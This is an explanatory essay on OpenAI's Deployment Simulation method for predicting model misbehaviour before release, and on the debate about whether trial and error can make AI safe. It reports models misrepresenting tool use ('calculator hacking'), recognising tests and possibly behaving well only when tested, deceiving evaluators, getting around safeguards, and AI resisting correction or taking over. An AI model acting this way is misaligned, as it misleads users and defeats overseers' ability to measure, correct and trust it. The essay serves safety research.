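Staged release finds a fault after somebody has started using the model. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to find some faults earlier, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the method:

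1. Choose messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, delete the current model's answer, and have the new model write one instead.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use a language model as a grader to count the known kinds.
4. Treat the share of bad answers as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.
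5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about using tools. It reports that the typical forecast rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

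The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's older method, which used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 7 times. Random guessing would get at least 12 right only about once in 600 tries, though that figure assumes the cases are independent, and they aren't fully.

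Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but did no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so the simple assumption was hard to beat.

The simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Luck alone would produce a result that good about one time in nine. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change, so this figure overstates how useful the method would have been at the time.

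The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Large errors remained even though the model and the conversations matched, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this mismatch.

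Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their search for unfamiliar misbehaviour would have caught it before that model's release. They treat this as limited evidence because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault.

Rare faults are much harder to find. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day in a product that handled a billion messages a day. To find rare but severe failures, the company continues to use tests in which people deliberately try to provoke them.

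Simulating an agent is harder because it acts on files and websites that keep changing. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies, and tried this on 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. At first, when a model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as the code as it stood at the time, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

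Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones for a rough independent check. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less.

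### Why it matters if a model recognises a test

A test of behaviour is supposed to show what a model will do when nobody is testing it. If the model can recognise the test, it may behave well only during the test. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of real tasks but never when it notices a test. If it notices 99% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.02%, a hundred times too low. Running more of the same tests would not correct this error, but it would make the developer more confident in the result.

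Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

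A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how people would check or judge its work. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking. They don't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but they make its good scores on those tests harder to trust.

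Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, at least for GPT-5.2, but a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed. The method also relies on models writing down their reasoning openly, because some kinds of deception are hard to detect from the answer alone. And a model with new abilities may meet situations that are rare in old conversations, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

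### How trial and error can fail

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues that this kind of learning won't work for some problems. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he reasons that if people can make AI safe by trying things and fixing what goes wrong, they will probably survive it, so researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on the cases where trial and error fails. This advice about where to direct effort doesn't show that those cases are likely.

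Two of the cases were already well known: AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, or it might behave well to deceive people. Wentworth focuses on more ordinary cases.

The first is that feedback can hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers make the software fail silently, so customers have as much trouble as before but the executive sees less of it. Training a model on human approval creates a similar incentive. It removes faults that raters notice and leaves those they overlook, some of which may score better than honest work. The developers then have less to learn from, even though their measurements have improved.

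People may also not know what to look for. An AI could design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, without anyone asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people over decades. Deployment Simulation has the same weakness because it evaluates one answer at a time. It could count flattering replies, but it couldn't measure their effect on someone who reads them for five years.

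Trial and error improves what people can measure quickly. Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. A campaigner can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Experiments help much less with advising Bob on whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Better proxies can reduce this problem for a while, as Meta's emoji filters and Chatbot Arena's style adjustment did. Christiano worries that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to notice when a proxy has failed.

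### When there is no second try

In all of Wentworth's ordinary cases, people might still discover the fault late and repair some of the damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a sufficiently powerful AI would take away that chance. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into "Before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction and people survive their mistakes, and "After", when it is strong enough to do both. Developers can test only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

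They compare this to choosing a dictator. You could make your colleague Bob the pretend dictator of a small town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still overpower him, and he knows it, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

One possible remedy is to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can tell a real opportunity from a fake. This is the most extreme case of the problem of recognisable tests. Replaying old conversations can't solve it, because no model had a real chance to take over in any of them.

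Developers also rely on being able to pause or repair a system, and that ability can fail. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could correct mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to maintain its battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

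In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people will not get them.

### What can people learn before the critical try?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that people may have only one chance to get the first truly dangerous system right. But he rejects the idea that people can't learn anything useful from earlier failures, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with the first point. He argues that researchers can create small versions of the problem, such as a model that pretends to behave well, and compare ways to prevent it. They can also try to understand what happens inside current models.

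Christiano also expects progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky does. He thinks that before an AI can invent a technology that would let it overpower humanity, slightly weaker systems will have done slightly less impressive things. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as they improve, so good behaviour won't have to persist through one enormous jump in ability.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the related argument that each AI needs only to align a slightly more capable successor. Aligning an AI means making it pursue what people intend. Small steps make each handover easier, but errors can accumulate. If each of 50 handovers independently has a 99% chance of success, all 50 succeed about 60% of the time. At 99.9% each, the figure is about 95%. The plan therefore needs either very reliable steps or a way to detect and repair a bad one before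 the next handover.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn something from earlier systems but argues that this is not enough, just as watching someone handle ten dollars won't show whether you can trust them with a billion. A reader who defended the essay on the forum LessWrong made the same point with the example of two people who need to sell enough paintings to pay the rent. If asked whether they will sell enough, it doesn't help to answer that selling paintings brings in money.

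Others replied that having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Each side in a war may get only one try, and one of them often wins. Having a single try makes failure worse, but the probability of failure depends on how hard the problem is and how well people have prepared. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can fail at a new task, but they can't show how often AI developers will fail.

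Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two sides. Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers a very cautious team with an AI about as capable as a large group of brilliant people. The AI mostly accepts correction, though its training has flaws. Harms thinks the team would probably fail to make it fully safe through trial and error, but sees no proof that it must. The essay gives the team a 75% chance of avoiding disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 30% from confusion about what the team really wants:

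0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

This is a rough guess, and multiplying the numbers assumes that the dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if a team good enough to avoid one danger would also tend to avoid the others, or close to zero if avoiding one made another more likely.

Harms compares testing an AI to testing an algebra student. One correct answer proves little, but a student who keeps solving new and harder problems without hints probably understands algebra. Wentworth answered that the comparison leaves out how often people are wrong about what they are measuring. Training rewards an AI for text that looks like an honest search for its own faults, and producing such text may be easier than doing the search. Wentworth thinks fields that learn well from trial and error usually have some check on their work, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

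Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving the deeper problem, so neither customers nor failed products will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. In the meantime, OpenAI's approach requires it to keep building and releasing systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop advancing AI because nobody has a theory that can predict how an AI will change as it becomes more powerful.

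### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Much of the dispute concerns how well lessons from one system apply to the next. Deployment Simulation measures a mild case of this. Its forecasts from one GPT-5 model to the next, in ordinary conversations, were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and once by a factor of 21. Errors of this size are tolerable when the company can correct a fault after release, but not if a single failure would be fatal. The models were also closely related, so the results provide little evidence about a much larger jump in ability.

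The long-running model's failures lend some support to both sides. OpenAI noticed them during limited use, stopped the model and made changes, in line with its policy. But a new ability had made the old tests inadequate, and one of the faults was a tendency to get around the safeguards. The failures also occurred inside the company, so keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the danger.

### Learning from another company's failures

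OpenAI published its account of the long-running model hoping that other developers would use it to prepare. A rival with a similar model can now test for the same behaviour without first experiencing the same failure. Sharing incidents also helps developers learn from rare faults they might not see themselves. If five companies each run a million similar tasks, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks has a 63% chance of appearing at any given company, but a 99% chance of appearing at one or more of the five.

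A company that reports its failures voluntarily can choose which to describe and how much to reveal. California and New York have therefore passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will in January 2027. The reports go to state authorities, so other companies will benefit only if somebody gives them enough detail to build a test. But too much detail could help people who want to misuse a model or get around its safeguards.

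Reporting can't resolve Wentworth's first objection, since a company can report only the failures it has noticed. It could also make companies miss more failures if they start treating few reports as a sign of safety, because those that look hardest for failures will tend to have the most to report.
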